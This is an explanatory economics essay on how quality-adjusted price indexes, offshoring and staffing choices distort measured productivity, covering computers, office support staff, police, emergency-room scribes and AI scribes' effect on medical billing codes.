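Until December 1985, BEA had no acceptable price index for computers and treated their prices as constant, according to BEA economists Wasshausen and Moulton in *The Role of Hedonic Methods in Measuring Real GDP in the United States*. A machine that cost the same as last year's counted as the same amount of output, however much faster it was. BEA then worked with IBM on a hedonic index, which prices a computer by its features. The method dates from the 1930s, when the analyst Court used it for cars, and Zvi Griliches brought it to the attention of price statisticians in 1961.

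The regression behind such an index looks like this:

price = constant + (value of a gigabyte of memory × gigabytes of memory) + (value of a gigabyte of disk × gigabytes of disk) + … + error

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index* (2011) relates the prices of 2,022 desktop computers listed on manufacturers' websites to their features. An extra gigabyte of memory added $25.77 to the price, and a 24-inch monitor in place of a 19-inch one added $233. If a manufacturer raises the memory of a $1,000 computer from 2.5 to 4 gigabytes without changing the price, the extra memory is worth 1.5 × $25.77, or $38.66. The adjusted price is therefore $961.34, a fall of about 3.9 percent, and each new machine counts as about 1.04 old ones.

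A typical $1,200 desktop had one gigabyte of memory and a 60-gigabyte disk in 2004. By 2010, a buyer could get eight gigabytes and a 700-gigabyte disk for the same money. A price index that showed no change over those six years would have been badly wrong, because it would have ignored the improvement in quality.

Some critics suspected that the hedonic method produced the steep price falls. Landefeld and Grimm (2000), in *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, compared it with a matched-model index, which involves no regression. Between late 1994 and late 1998, desktop prices fell 31.0 percent a year on the hedonic index and 30.6 percent on the matched-model index. The two agree because manufacturers had to cut the prices of older models whenever faster ones appeared. The average price of a desktop, unadjusted for quality, fell only 8.7 percent a year from 1995 to 1999.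 Hedonic methods can also raise measured inflation, as they did slightly for rents and video recorders.

The method can still produce errors, because the index won't reflect an important new feature if the equation leaves it out. Ernst Berndt and Neal Rappaport estimated that personal computer prices fell 39.8 percent a year from 1995 to 1999, while BEA's index fell 33.3 percent a year. Over four years, the same spending on computers would look about 50 percent larger in real terms under their estimate than under BEA's.

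### A factory with lower sales and higher output

Suppose a factory sells 10,000 computers in one year and 9,000 the next, at $1,000 each in both years. The new machines are so much better that the quality-adjusted price falls 30 percent. The factory also cuts its staff from 100 to 80.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers sold | 10,000 | 9,000 | −10% |
| Sales (nominal output) | $10 million | $9 million | −10% |
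| Quality-adjusted price index | 100 | 70 | −30% |
| Real output | $10 million | $12.9 million | +29% |
| Staff | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Sales per worker | $100,000 | $112,500 | +12.5% |
| Real output per worker | $100,000 | $160,700 | +61% |

Real output is $9 million ÷ 0.70, or about $12.9 million. Each worker makes 12.5 percent more machines, and each machine counts as 1.43 old ones, so real output per worker rises 61 percent. Most of the measured gain comes from better design. If the quality-adjusted price had really fallen only 20 percent, real output would have risen 12.5 percent and real output per worker 41 percent.

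The designers may also work for a different company. A computer maker that buys faster chips and fits them into the same cases has not done much more itself. BEA is supposed to allow for this by subtracting the quality-adjusted chips from the computer maker's output. Until January 1996, however, it adjusted only the computers for quality, so the accounts credited computer makers with improvements made by chip makers.

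### Manufacturing without the computer industry

Houseman recalculated manufacturing growth without the computer and electronic products industry, which includes semiconductors and telecommunications equipment. For a fair comparison, she also removed the industry from the private-sector total.

| Period | Manufacturing growth as a share of private-sector growth | The same, without the computer industry |
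|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 99% | 94% |
| 1979–2000 | 97% | 45% |
| 2000–2016 | 63% | 12% |

Excluding the computer industry, real manufacturing output grew about 1.4 percent a year both from 1979 to 2000 and from 2000 to 2007. In 2016 it was more than 6 percent below its 2007 level, so its growth from 2000 to 2016 averaged only about 0.2 percent a year. From 1977 to 2016 the computer industry's real output grew 19,257 percent, or about 14 percent a year, while that of all other manufacturing grew 45 percent in total.

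Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon (2015), in *Measuring Manufacturing*, estimated that manufacturing grew 3.6 percent a year in the decade before the 2008 recession, and 1.2 percent a year without the computer industry. The industry produced only 10 to 13 percent of manufacturing value added, but its real output grew 22 percent a year. A share of about 11 percent growing at 22 percent a year adds 2.4 percentage points, which is the whole difference. Computer prices have a much smaller effect on GDP growth. Wasshausen and Moulton estimated that adjusting them for quality added less than 0.1 percentage points a year from 2001 to 2005, because computers made up only about 0.8 percent of final sales.

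In dollars, shipments of American-made computers and semiconductors were roughly flat from 2002 until the 2008 recession. The official price index for microprocessors fell 52 percent a year from 1997 to 2011. IndustryWeek's *No, American Manufacturing Isn't Really Booming* reported that the computer and electronics industry's value added had risen 45 percent since 1997 in current dollars and 699 percent after adjusting for prices. Production was also moving to Asia, and the share of the world's personal computers assembled in the United States fell from about 12 percent in 2001 to about 5 percent in 2012.

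Some state figures were even more misleading. Oregon, which has a large chip industry, had the fastest manufacturing growth in the country from 1997 to 2007, at 15.1 percent a year. Without computers and electronics, the rate was 1.1 percent and Oregon ranked 25th.

Including the computer industry also changes the explanation for lost jobs. From 1977 to 2016, manufacturing employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than private-sector employment. Faster productivity growth accounts for 85 percent of that gap if the computer industry is included and 39 percent if it is not. A widely cited Ball State University report used similar arithmetic to attribute 3.9 million missing jobs in the computer industry to productivity growth between 2000 and 2010, more than five times as many jobs as the industry lost. Houseman calls this absurd, since a better computer does not take fewer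 people to assemble.

Her figures are consistent with a large rise in productivity outside the computer industry. Manufacturing employment fell 20 percent from 2000 to 2007 while output in the rest of manufacturing grew 1.4 percent a year, so output per worker there must have grown more than 4 percent a year. Automation could be part of the reason, but so could the closure of plants that needed the most labour. When Chinese imports hit American makers of wooden bedroom and dining-room furniture, most of the large plants closed. The economist Thomas Holmes looked into two very large plants that had survived and found that one imported all its wooden furniture from China. Closures like these raise average output per worker even if no factory installs a new machine.

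The car industry shows a similar gap between real output and the number of units made. From 2000 to 2007 the number of vehicles built in the United States fell nearly 5 percent a year, while the industry's real value added grew about 3.5 percent a year. Houseman attributes the difference partly to quality adjustment and partly to the industry's restructuring and its use of foreign suppliers.

### What buyers gained

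The computer industry's output was nonetheless real. Landefeld and Grimm argue that statisticians should price computers by their computing power, just as price collectors track strawberries by weight because boxes vary in size. A firm that can replace ten old servers with one new one gains substantially, and it gains just as much if the new server comes from a factory with fewer staff. Houseman agrees that the agencies should adjust for quality.

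Real output is therefore the right measure of how much computing power buyers received, and economists need it to estimate what computers contributed to growth in the rest of the economy. It is a poor guide to whether factories are busy, how many people they need or whether the United States is a good place to build computers. Sales, numbers of machines, employment and world market share are better measures of those. The series without the computer industry is the most useful for judging the condition of most factories, though leaving out the fastest-growing industry makes any sector look weaker. Real output is also only an estimate of value, because a hedonic equation counts the market price of a computer's memory whether or not the owner ever uses it.

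### Later changes to the chip price index

After 2010 the official price index for microprocessors fell much more slowly than before. Sawyer and So note in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics study, that the slowdown came just as a major manufacturer changed its pricing. Houseman, citing work by David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, identifies the company as Intel.

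At that time the agency used a matched-model index, which works well if a company cuts the prices of its old chips when it launches faster ones. If the company leaves the old prices alone, the index hardly falls, even though buyers of the new chips get more for their money. The index then probably understated the industry's real output.

Published manufacturing output was about the same in 2016 as in 2007, while private-sector output rose about 11 percent. The slower fall in computer prices accounts for a significant part of the difference. Some of the stagnation may have been a measurement error, if the price indexes missed part of the decline in prices. Manufacturing output outside the computer industry fell more than 6 percent, and that figure does not depend on chip prices in the same way.

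The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since moved to a hedonic method for desktop chips that accounts for features such as the number of cores, clock frequency and cache memory. It added a further correction for bias starting with the January 2024 figures, according to its *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024).

### Savings on foreign parts

Official figures may also overstate manufacturing output outside the computer industry. To calculate a factory's real value added, BEA adjusts its output and its purchases separately for price changes, then subtracts the purchases from the output. *Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing* (Houseman, Kurz and colleagues, 2011) showed that this method overstates real value added when factories switch to cheaper foreign suppliers.

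Suppose a factory sells $3,000 worth of goods a year and uses 100 parts, which it buys from an American supplier for $10 each. It then switches to identical foreign parts at $6, so its spending on parts falls from $1,000 to $600. Neither price index records this drop, because the index for American producers follows the American supplier, which still charges $10, and the import price index follows the foreign supplier, which still charges $6.

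Because no price seems to have changed, the statistician infers that the factory is using 40 percent fewer parts. Its real value added appears to rise from $2,000 to $2,400, or 20 percent, although it makes the same goods from the same parts. The $400 saving is genuine, but it comes from buying parts at a lower price, and the accounts record it as extra production. If the factory passes on part of the saving through lower prices, its customers gain too.

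To correct the price index for parts, the economists used a formula by Erwin Diewert and Alice Nakamura:

overstatement of price growth = (1 + measured price growth) × increase in the low-cost suppliers' share × their discount

Measured prices for farm, construction and mining machinery rose 3.5 percent in 2006. The share of developing countries rose by almost 3.5 percentage points that year, and their discount was about 40 percent. Measured price growth was therefore overstated by 1.035 × 0.035 × 0.40, or about 1.4 percentage points, and the correct increase was about 2.1 percent.

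The discount is the weak point of the calculation because nobody records it directly. In import price data, goods from developing countries were on average 63 percent cheaper than similar goods from rich ones, but some were probably of lower quality. When the same importer added a supplier in a developing country, the discount was 44 percent. After a statistical adjustment for quality, it was about 25 percent. Case studies and press reports mostly gave discounts of 30 to 50 percent for goods from countries such as China.

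Imported materials rose from under 17 percent of the materials American manufacturers used in 1997 to 25 percent in 2007. Using a range of discounts for imported materials, Houseman and colleagues estimated that official figures for those years overstated manufacturing's annual growth in real value added by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points and in total factor productivity by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The error was small next to the growth of the computer industry, but it could account for a fifth to a half of real value-added growth in the rest of manufacturing.

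These estimates come from an earlier version of the national accounts, in which manufacturing grew 3.0 percent a year from 1997 to 2007, and 0.9 percent without the computer industry. The later version gives the 3.6 and 1.2 percent reported above. The computer industry accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in both versions, so the revisions do not change Houseman's main finding. The offshoring estimates also leave out imported machinery and services, which could add to the error. The economist William Alterman proposed surveying the firms that buy parts, which would record the saving directly.

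### Industries that used computers

Houseman's work is mostly about the industry that makes computers. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, studied the factories that bought them. They ranked 387 manufacturing industries by the share of investment that went to computers and tracked those industries from 1980 to 2009. They measured productivity as real shipments per worker.

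Across all 387 industries, productivity appeared to grow much faster where computer investment was higher. An industry one standard deviation above the average in computer investment gained about 10 percent more per decade. Almost all of this difference came from computer makers. Among the other 359 industries, productivity grew a few percent more in heavy computer users than in the rest during the late 1990s, but that lead was gone by 2009.

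Spending on computers could be a poor measure of modern production methods, so the economists also used government surveys from 1988 and 1993 of 17 advanced technologies, including robots and computer-controlled machine tools. Among the 120 industries with data, those that used more of the technologies had faster productivity growth in the 1980s and 1990s, but they made little further gain relative to the other industries after 1999.

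The economists then looked at output and employment separately. If computers had cut costs, the industries using them heavily should have lowered their prices and sold more. Instead, their shipments began to fall in the 1990s relative to those of other industries, and their employment fell even faster. An industry whose output falls 10 percent while its workforce falls 15 percent has raised output per worker by about 6 percent. Where the study found productivity gains, they came about this way.

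Sales in dollars and real shipments both fell, and the two most obvious explanations each account for only one of these declines. If customers wanted little more of a product when it became cheaper, sales in dollars would fall, but real shipments should not. If the price indexes missed improvements in quality, real shipments would look too low, but sales in dollars would not fall.

Automation does not fit the timing well either. The relative job losses in these industries were heaviest from the early 1990s to the early 2000s. They then stopped, even though employment in manufacturing as a whole was collapsing. However, this comparison would miss any gains that computers brought to all industries equally, and it does not cover shops, banks and offices, where businesses had put most of their computers.

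## Offices that cut support staff to pay for computers

Peter Sassone's *Office Productivity* examined how office staff spent the working day, whereas economists studying whether computers helped offices usually compared firms' spending on the machines with their sales or earnings. Between 1985 and 1994, Sassone, an economist, studied 20 departments of five large American corporations: a manufacturer, a consumer products company, a financial services firm, a bank and an electric utility. The departments employed 1,719 people in 95 offices, including engineers, accountants, underwriters and bank branch staff.

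After his first few cost-benefit analyses of computer systems, Sassone thought he had found a bigger problem. Managers and professionals were spending much of their time on work that lower-paid colleagues could have done, because their offices had too few support staff. Some companies had made the shortage worse by cutting support jobs to pay for computers. Sassone thought this explained much of why computers had raised white-collar productivity so little.

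### How managers and professionals spent their time

Each employee logged their hours on a form that listed the office's tasks. Sassone assigned each task to the lowest rank of staff who could reasonably do it, and put non-productive time in a separate category. The table shows his averages, grouped by level of work, as percentages of each staff group's time.

| Position | People | Work at own level | Lower-level work | Higher-level work | Non-productive time |
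|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 197 | 30 | 55 | – | 15 |
| Senior professionals | 550 | 42 | 42 | 4 | 12 |
| Junior professionals | 336 | 52 | 23 | 9 | 16 |
| Technical support | 311 | 68 | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Administrative support | 325 | 82 | – | 7 | 11 |

The higher people's jobs were, the less of their time they spent on work at that level. Sassone called this the "law of diminishing specialization of office work". His interviews suggested that senior executives, whom he did not ask to keep diaries, were an exception because they had enough secretaries and could delegate more easily.

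The figure for managers somewhat overstates the problem. About half of their lower-level work was senior professional work, such as engineering done by the head of an engineering team, and some of these first-line and middle managers may have been the best people to do it. Time spent on support tasks is harder to justify. These tasks took up 17 percent of managers' time and 24 percent of senior professionals' time, and a senior professional in a typical department cost 2.4 times as much as an administrative worker.

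### Why support staff went first

In Sassone's explanation, companies control staffing by headcount rather than total payroll. When a department can add five people, its manager tends to hire professionals, because a department with more of them has more prestige and its manager can expect better pay. When the company has to shrink, it sets a number of jobs to cut, and support workers go first because they seem less important and are easier to replace. After a few business cycles, the department has too many managers and professionals. Routine promotions have a similar effect in companies that have stopped hiring, because they turn professionals into managers and some support workers into professionals.

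Office computer systems cost far more than typewriters and filing cabinets had, and many firms paid for them by cutting support staff, expecting software to take over the staff's work. The software often did less of that work than expected, and managers and professionals had to do the rest.

National employment figures are consistent with this account. Attewell reports that the number of managers in the United States rose from 7.3 million in 1972 to 14.2 million in 1988, while clerical employment grew much more slowly. One large insurer introduced e-mail and office automation to control its overhead, and ended up with far fewer clerical jobs and many new managerial ones. But Attewell offers a different explanation. He argues that computers made it easy to produce performance data, and executives who wanted more control over their staff then needed more managers to collect and study it. If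 he is right, a company could have become top-heavy even if it had kept all its secretaries.

### Police officers in office jobs

Police forces in England and Wales are a recent example of staffing by head count. For several years the government made part of their funding conditional on maintaining officer numbers, and forces cannot make officers redundant. According to the National Audit Office's *Police productivity* (2025), forces under financial pressure left civilian posts empty and used more officers in civilian roles, although civilian staff cost less.

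Police chiefs estimated that 6,000 officers were in jobs that civilian staff could do, according to Police Oracle's *Abolishing officer target would allow chiefs to establish a ‘balanced workforce’*. This practice costs at least £55 million a year, according to evidence to a parliamentary inquiry cited in the Public Accounts Committee's *Transparent police finances and performance must replace govt’s ‘light touch’ oversight*. If both estimates describe the same officers, that is about £9,000 per officer a year.

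The government abolished the head-count rule from April 2026, and HM Treasury acknowledged in *Treasury Minutes* (2026) that the rule had sometimes led forces to place officers in support functions. In July 2026, more than 12,000 officers were still in support roles, including over 200 in human resources, according to Police Professional's *Home Office hails officer redeployment after neighbourhood policing boost* (2026). Some of those roles may need an officer's experience. The National Audit Office found that the Home Office has no agreed definition of police productivity, so nobody knows how much police work the country lost this way.

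### The 15 percent saving

To estimate what top-heavy staffing cost, Sassone took a typical department of 91 people with an annual payroll of $4.3 million. Each week it had to complete a fixed number of hours of each kind of work, including 165 of management and 1,094 of administrative support. He assumed that the company could redesign jobs to resemble those in the most specialised quarter of the departments he studied, so that managers would spend 50 percent of their time on management instead of 27 percent. He then used linear programming to find the cheapest mix of staff that could do the required work.

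The solution had 6 managers instead of 11, 23 senior professionals instead of 28, and 26 administrative workers instead of 18. The total fell to 83.6 people and the payroll to $3.6 million, a saving of 15.7 percent. Sassone wrote that savings on this scale would more than double the profits of many companies.

About half of the saving comes from Sassone's assumption that non-productive time would fall from about 13 to 5 percent of hours, not from the staffing mix. This assumption accounts for the whole reduction in head count, because the department needs 3,177 hours of productive work a week, which would take 83.6 people (3,177 ÷ 0.95 ÷ 40) whatever their jobs. If non-productive time had stayed the same, the cheaper mix would have saved roughly 8 percent. Sassone says his method does not need the assumption, but his main figure includes it.

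Even 8 percent is far more than the £55 million estimated for the police, which is about 0.4 percent of the pay bill. But that estimate covers only officers in the wrong posts. It leaves out support work that officers do as part of front-line jobs, such as the 210,000 hours they spent in 2022–23 removing sensitive information from the files of cases that never led to a charge.

### A model office

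Sassone also built a small model to show what happens when a company buys computers and cuts support staff together. His imaginary office has 4 managers, 20 professionals and 12 support workers, who all work 40 hours a week, or 1,440 hours in total. Managers spend 30 percent of their time on management, which comes to 48 hours. Non-productive time takes 192 hours. That leaves 1,200 hours for professional work and support work:

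professional work + support work = 1,200

Each hour of management or professional work creates two hours of support work, such as typing, filing and arranging meetings:

support work = 2 × (48 + professional work)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 3 × professional work + 96 = 1,200, so the office does 368 hours of professional work a week and 832 hours of support work. The 12 support workers can do only 432 of those support hours. Managers and professionals do the other 400, and professionals spend more time on support work than on their own work.

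Now the company buys word processors that make support work 25 percent more efficient, and cuts six of the 12 support workers. The hours available fall from 1,200 to 984. Each hour of management or professional work now needs 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6, hours of support:

professional work + 1.6 × (48 + professional work) = 984

The answer is 349 hours. Professional work falls about 5 percent because managers and professionals now have to do 419 hours of support tasks, even though everyone has become faster at them. The payroll falls 8 percent, from $2.26 million to $2.08 million.

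### Output per employee rises as output falls

Sassone reports the change in professional work and in payroll, but not professional work per employee. His figures imply that it rises from 10.2 hours a week (368 ÷ 36) to 11.6 (349 ÷ 30), or about 14 percent. Since everyone works the same hours, output per hour rises by the same percentage. A company that judged the office by output per employee would conclude that the computers and the cuts had succeeded, although the office was producing less.

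Sassone calls cases like this "squarely the wrong decisions". Yet he defines office productivity as either professional output per office hour or the cost of a unit of professional output, and the decision raises productivity by the first definition. By the second, payroll cost per hour of professional work falls about 3 percent, before counting the computers. If they cost more than about $63,000 a year, the gain disappears. If they cost the full $180,000 that the company saves on pay, professional work becomes about 5 percent more expensive.

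The table compares this case with others. The per-employee figures and the last row are not Sassone's, but follow from his equations.

| Change in the office | Staff | Professional work, in hours' worth a week | Change | Change per employee | Change in payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 368 | – | – | – |
| Six support jobs cut, no new technology | 30 | 296 | −20% | −3% | −8% |
| Six cut, professional work 25% more efficient | 30 | 317 | −14% | +3% | −8% |
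| Six cut, support work 25% more efficient | 30 | 349 | −5% | +14% | −8% |
| No cuts, professional work 25% more efficient | 36 | 394 | +7% | +7% | 0 |
| No cuts, support work 25% more efficient | 36 | 432 | +17% | +17% | 0 |

Technology that helps professionals raises output little in these offices because support work is the bottleneck. An engineer with a better workstation does 25 percent more engineering per hour, but each of those hours now creates 2.5 hours of support work instead of two. With no additional support staff, professionals have to spend more of the week on that work, so output rises only 7 percent. If the company also cuts six support jobs, output falls 14 percent.

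The last row shows that the cuts did not cause the rise in output per employee. With the same word processors and all 12 support workers, the office would have produced 17 percent more than before, both in total and per employee.

A company that only wanted the old output at a lower cost would also have done better to keep its support staff. Once it had the word processors, it could have cut four support workers, saved $120,000 and produced about 2 percent more professional work than at the start. Cutting four of the 20 professionals instead would have saved $300,000 and produced about 3 percent more than at the start, because the remaining professionals would have spent less of their time on support tasks.

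### Does this explain the productivity paradox?

The model fits the stagnation of American productivity only when new technology helps professionals and the company cuts support staff. In that case, a 25 percent improvement in professional work raises labour productivity by 3 percent per hour. Labour productivity rises more in every other row of the table where the office has new technology. If most offices had bought word processors for typing and filing, the model predicts that productivity would have risen noticeably, even with the cuts.

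Statisticians would have had trouble detecting either result, because the departments Sassone studied did underwriting, accounting, marketing and engineering for their own companies, which did not sell that work separately. If an underwriting department did 5 percent less work, the insurer's sales might not suffer for years, but the saved hours would count at once. The department's measured productivity could therefore rise by more than 14 percent.

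Morgan Stanley economist Stephen Roach thought much of the 1990s rise in profits came from this kind of saving. He argued in Issues in Science and Technology that companies were making do with less, whereas lasting productivity growth comes from combining more workers with more equipment. He observed that employment growth in white-collar services had slowed most among support workers, and he blamed production bottlenecks at Boeing and the railway Union Pacific on earlier cost cutting.

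### How far the model can be trusted

The model office is invented. Sassone studied each real department only once, so he could not compare any of them before and after it bought computers or cut staff. He bases his claim that computers led companies to cut support jobs on conversations with managers, and he describes his explanations for top-heavy staffing as hypotheses.

The fall in output also depends on the assumption that the software makes support work 25 percent more efficient. With six cuts, output would stay at 368 hours if the gain were about 35 percent, and would rise if it were larger. A 35 percent gain in typing or filing is plausible. Attewell surveyed firms in the New York area and obtained complete figures for 489 computer applications. Managers reported that output per worker on the affected tasks had risen 78 percent on average.

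The same managers, however, reported that the volume of work had risen 76 percent. People wrote more drafts, produced more drawings and sent more copies. If support work in Sassone's office grew as much, it would take almost as many hours as before (1.76 ÷ 1.78 = 0.99). Professional work would then drop about 19 percent after the cuts, nearly as much as with no new technology. The model's main weakness is therefore its fixed ratio of two hours of support to each hour of other work, which can make its estimates too high or too low.

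Two studies that Attewell describes suggest that professionals who did their own typing made more work for themselves. In an experiment by Card and colleagues, writers made nearly five times as many changes on a word processor as they did by hand, and independent judges found the documents no better overall. Pentland studied more than a thousand tax auditors with laptops. Auditors believed that word-processed reports would persuade more taxpayers to accept an unfavourable result, but Pentland found no such effect in the files, and none of the computer's functions was associated with faster work.

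The ratio of support work to professional work could also fall. Executives who cut support staff sometimes argued that much support work was unnecessary and would disappear with the staff. In Sassone's equations, an office that cuts six support workers and drops a quarter of its support work loses less than 1 percent of its professional work, even with no new technology. Starting from a different ratio changes the results less. With one hour of support instead of two, the word processors and cuts reduce professional work by 9 percent, and with three hours, by 3 percent. Professional work per employee rises in both cases.

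Sassone's model uses hours of professional work as a stand-in for output and assigns every hour the same value. It may exaggerate the loss of value, because the hours a lawyer loses to filing may be the least useful of the week. It could also understate the loss, because it omits any harm from interruptions and counts an hour of typing by a professional as equal to an hour by a trained typist, who is probably faster.

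The sample was not random either. Ten of the 20 departments belonged to one bank, and a single engineering department supplied 476 of the 1,719 people. Companies that let a researcher study their staffing may have already suspected a problem with it. The averages are good evidence that the problem existed in several kinds of office, but only weak evidence of how common or costly it was nationwide.

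### What happens when support staff are added

*Impact of scribes on emergency medicine doctors' productivity and patient throughput* (Walker, Ben-Meir and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of the opposite change, giving professionals more help. Scribes were randomly assigned to some of the shifts of 88 emergency doctors at five Australian hospitals. A scribe follows the doctor with a computer, writes up the notes, arranges tests and books beds. Doctors saw 1.31 patients an hour with a scribe and 1.13 without one, a gain of 16 percent. The median patient's stay fell from 192 to 173 minutes.

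A doctor cost about $130 an hour and a scribe about $16, so adding a scribe raised the cost of an hour by 12 percent. It also raised the number of patients by 16 percent, so the cost per patient fell about 3 percent, before the expense of training scribes. Counting both people's hours, however, patients per hour of staff time fell 42 percent, from 1.13 to 0.66. This is the reverse of Sassone's office with its six cuts, since the hospital treated each patient at a slightly lower cost even though output per employee fell.

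Unlike Sassone's studies, the trial used random assignment, but its measure, patients per hour, does not account for how ill the patients were. Doctors knew when they had a scribe and chose which patients to see, so some may have picked simpler cases. Errors or near misses involving a scribe occurred in about one consultation in 300. The researchers also left out unpaid overtime that doctors spent writing notes, which probably made doctors without scribes look more productive than they were.

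Doctors still do a lot of clerical work. *Influence of Scribes on Patient-Physician Communication in Primary Care Encounters* cites an estimate that American primary care doctors spend nearly six hours of the working day on electronic records, with 44 percent of that time going to clerical tasks. Dutch general practitioners spend only 60 percent of their time on direct patient care, according to *Ambient scribe in general practice*. These figures resemble Sassone's, though they don't show how much of the work existed on paper before computers.

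The loss may be temporary. *Physician Productivity and Supervision* reports that doctors' productivity fell when practices first introduced electronic records, and later recovered only to its old level in the primary care practices that researchers followed. Even that recovery may be incomplete if doctors now finish their records in the evening.

### Offices that did gain

Sassone distinguished professional offices from back offices, which handle payroll, billing or insurance claims. In a back office, the clerical work arrives from outside, and replacing clerks with machines in the 1960s and 1970s was largely successful. Managers and professionals create the support work themselves in a professional office, so technology that makes them faster can increase the need for clerks. Sassone thought that companies, encouraged by computer salespeople, had applied the lesson of back offices to professional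 offices.

Peter Weill's study of 33 valve-making businesses, which Attewell describes, supports the distinction. Weill divided the businesses' spending on information technology from 1982 to 1987 by purpose. Spending on routine transactions, such as entering orders and paying suppliers, made up 22 percent of the total and was associated with higher returns on assets and fewer office staff relative to sales. The other 78 percent went on e-mail, accounting and systems meant to win market share, and had no general link with better performance. Weill did not report how large the gains from routine systems were, and 33 businesses in one industry are a small sample.

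Other firms may have gained because their managers reorganised the work. Cron and Sobol compared 138 medical supply wholesalers and found that the most computerised ones did either very well or very badly. This would be expected if computers help firms that adjust their staff and procedures and hurt those that do not. But Gary Loveman found no similar split among 60 large manufacturing businesses.

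The strongest evidence against a general failure comes from Brynjolfsson and Hitt, who studied almost the same years as Sassone's diaries and found that a firm's output grew along with its computer capital, especially over the long run. Staffing mistakes therefore cannot have wiped out the benefits of computers in most large companies. They could still have delayed or reduced those benefits, and the larger long-run effect would make sense if firms took several years to correct the mistakes. Sassone's data cannot settle this, because he recorded how people spent their time, not what their departments produced.

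## Medical billing after electronic records and AI scribes

American doctors spend much of the working day writing notes, which also justify their bills. A fuller note can support a higher charge for the same visit, so software that helps doctors write fuller notes can raise what insurers pay without changing patients' care. Statisticians then have to decide whether the extra spending reflects more care or higher prices, and their usual method counts it as more care.

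### How a visit becomes a bill

Doctors bill most office visits under codes 99202 to 99205 for new patients and 99211 to 99215 for established ones. The last digit is the level, and higher levels pay more. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, a study by the health data company Trilliant Health, explains that the rules changed in 2021 to put less weight on how much of the patient's history and examination the doctor wrote down. The level now depends on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the total time spent. Coding intensity is how high the billed codes are for a given group of patients.

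Each code is worth a number of relative value units. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, multiplies that number by a dollar rate, about $32 in 2025, to set its payment.

An AI scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. According to Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research firm, the complete record may show that a visit was long or complex enough to bill at level 4 or 5. Scribes often suggest codes that a doctor might have left out.

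Notes also affect payments to hospitals and insurers. Hospitals receive a fixed sum per stay that depends on the patient's diagnoses, so recording a complication can raise the payment. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a set amount per member, and pays more for members with more recorded illnesses. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) point out in *Policy brief* that fuller notes benefit the doctor when insurers pay by the visit, but mainly benefit the insurer in Medicare Advantage.

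### Twenty visits at a higher level

Suppose a clinic has 100 visits a month, all billed at level 3 for $100 each. After it installs an AI scribe, the notes for 20 of those visits support billing at level 4, for $150 each. The clinic's monthly income rises from $10,000 to $11,000 (80 × $100 + 20 × $150), although the doctors see the same patients for the same number of hours.

Whether real output also rises by 10 percent depends on the price index. Khatchadourian and Santiago (2021) explain in *Medical Care in the Consumer Price and Producer Price Programs* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the matched-model method for medical care, which follows the price of the same service at the same provider. That price is what the provider receives, not what it bills. Neither the $100 price nor the $150 price has changed, so the index does not move and real output rises 10 percent.

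The Bureau of Economic Analysis deflates spending on physicians with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price index for doctors' offices, so the example holds for the national accounts. That index rose from 100 in December 1993 to 162.7 in April 2026, or about 1.5 percent a year (*Producer Price Index by Industry*, 2026). A general move to higher billing codes would not appear in it.

| | Spending | Price index | Real output |
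|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scribe | $10,000 | 100 | $10,000 |
| After, index follows the price of each code | $11,000 | 100 | $11,000 |
| After, index follows the average payment per visit | $11,000 | 110 | $10,000 |

An index of average payments is correct here if the care has not changed. It would be wrong if the clinic had started seeing sicker patients, for the same reason it misled the statistician in the law firm example. The Bureau of Labor Statistics aims to track a service of constant quality, but a price collector knows only the billing code, not what happened during the visit.

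Since 2015 the agency has also published disease-based indexes, which track the total cost of treating an episode of a particular illness. Such an index could record the clinic's extra $1,000 as a price rise. But fuller notes also list more illnesses. Dai and colleagues cite a study at Texas Oncology, a group of cancer clinics, in which scribes raised the number of recorded diagnoses from 3.0 to 4.1 a visit. If each added diagnosis counted as another episode, the cost per episode would seem to fall, and real output would again look higher than it was.

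### Electronic records in the 2010s

The same worry arose when hospitals and practices replaced paper with electronic records, which Congress began to subsidise in 2009. Templates and copied text made it easy to document more. In 2012 the health secretary and the attorney general warned hospital associations that some providers seemed to be using the systems to inflate bills.

In a 2014 article, the economist Leila Agha used 2.5 million Medicare admissions from 1998 to 2005 to compare hospitals before and after they adopted health information technology. Adoption was associated with a 1.3 percent rise in billed charges, which was only on the edge of statistical significance. Agha found no savings even five years after adoption, and little effect on the quality of care.

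In a 2014 study, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that had recently adopted electronic records with similar hospitals that had not. They found no significant difference between the two groups in the growth of Medicare payments or of the recorded severity of patients' conditions. This is good evidence against the claim that electronic records caused a surge in overbilling, but it cannot rule out a rise common to all hospitals.

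Coding intensity rose before AI scribes were common. Trilliant Health cites an estimate that hospitals received $14.6 billion more in 2019 than they would have under earlier coding practices. In doctors' offices, the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45.0 percent in 2023.

### What scribes do for doctors

The share of surveyed clinicians who use AI for notes or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*. Hospitals mostly bought scribes to relieve doctors of paperwork. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reported that burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, so other changes that month could explain some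 or all of the drop.

Two randomised trials of AI scribes had a control group. In one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two commercial scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time writing notes than the control group. Doctors using Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7 percent less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both scribe groups reported somewhat lower stress and burnout. They used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so regular users might save more time than these averages suggest. They "occasionally" noticed clinically significant errors.

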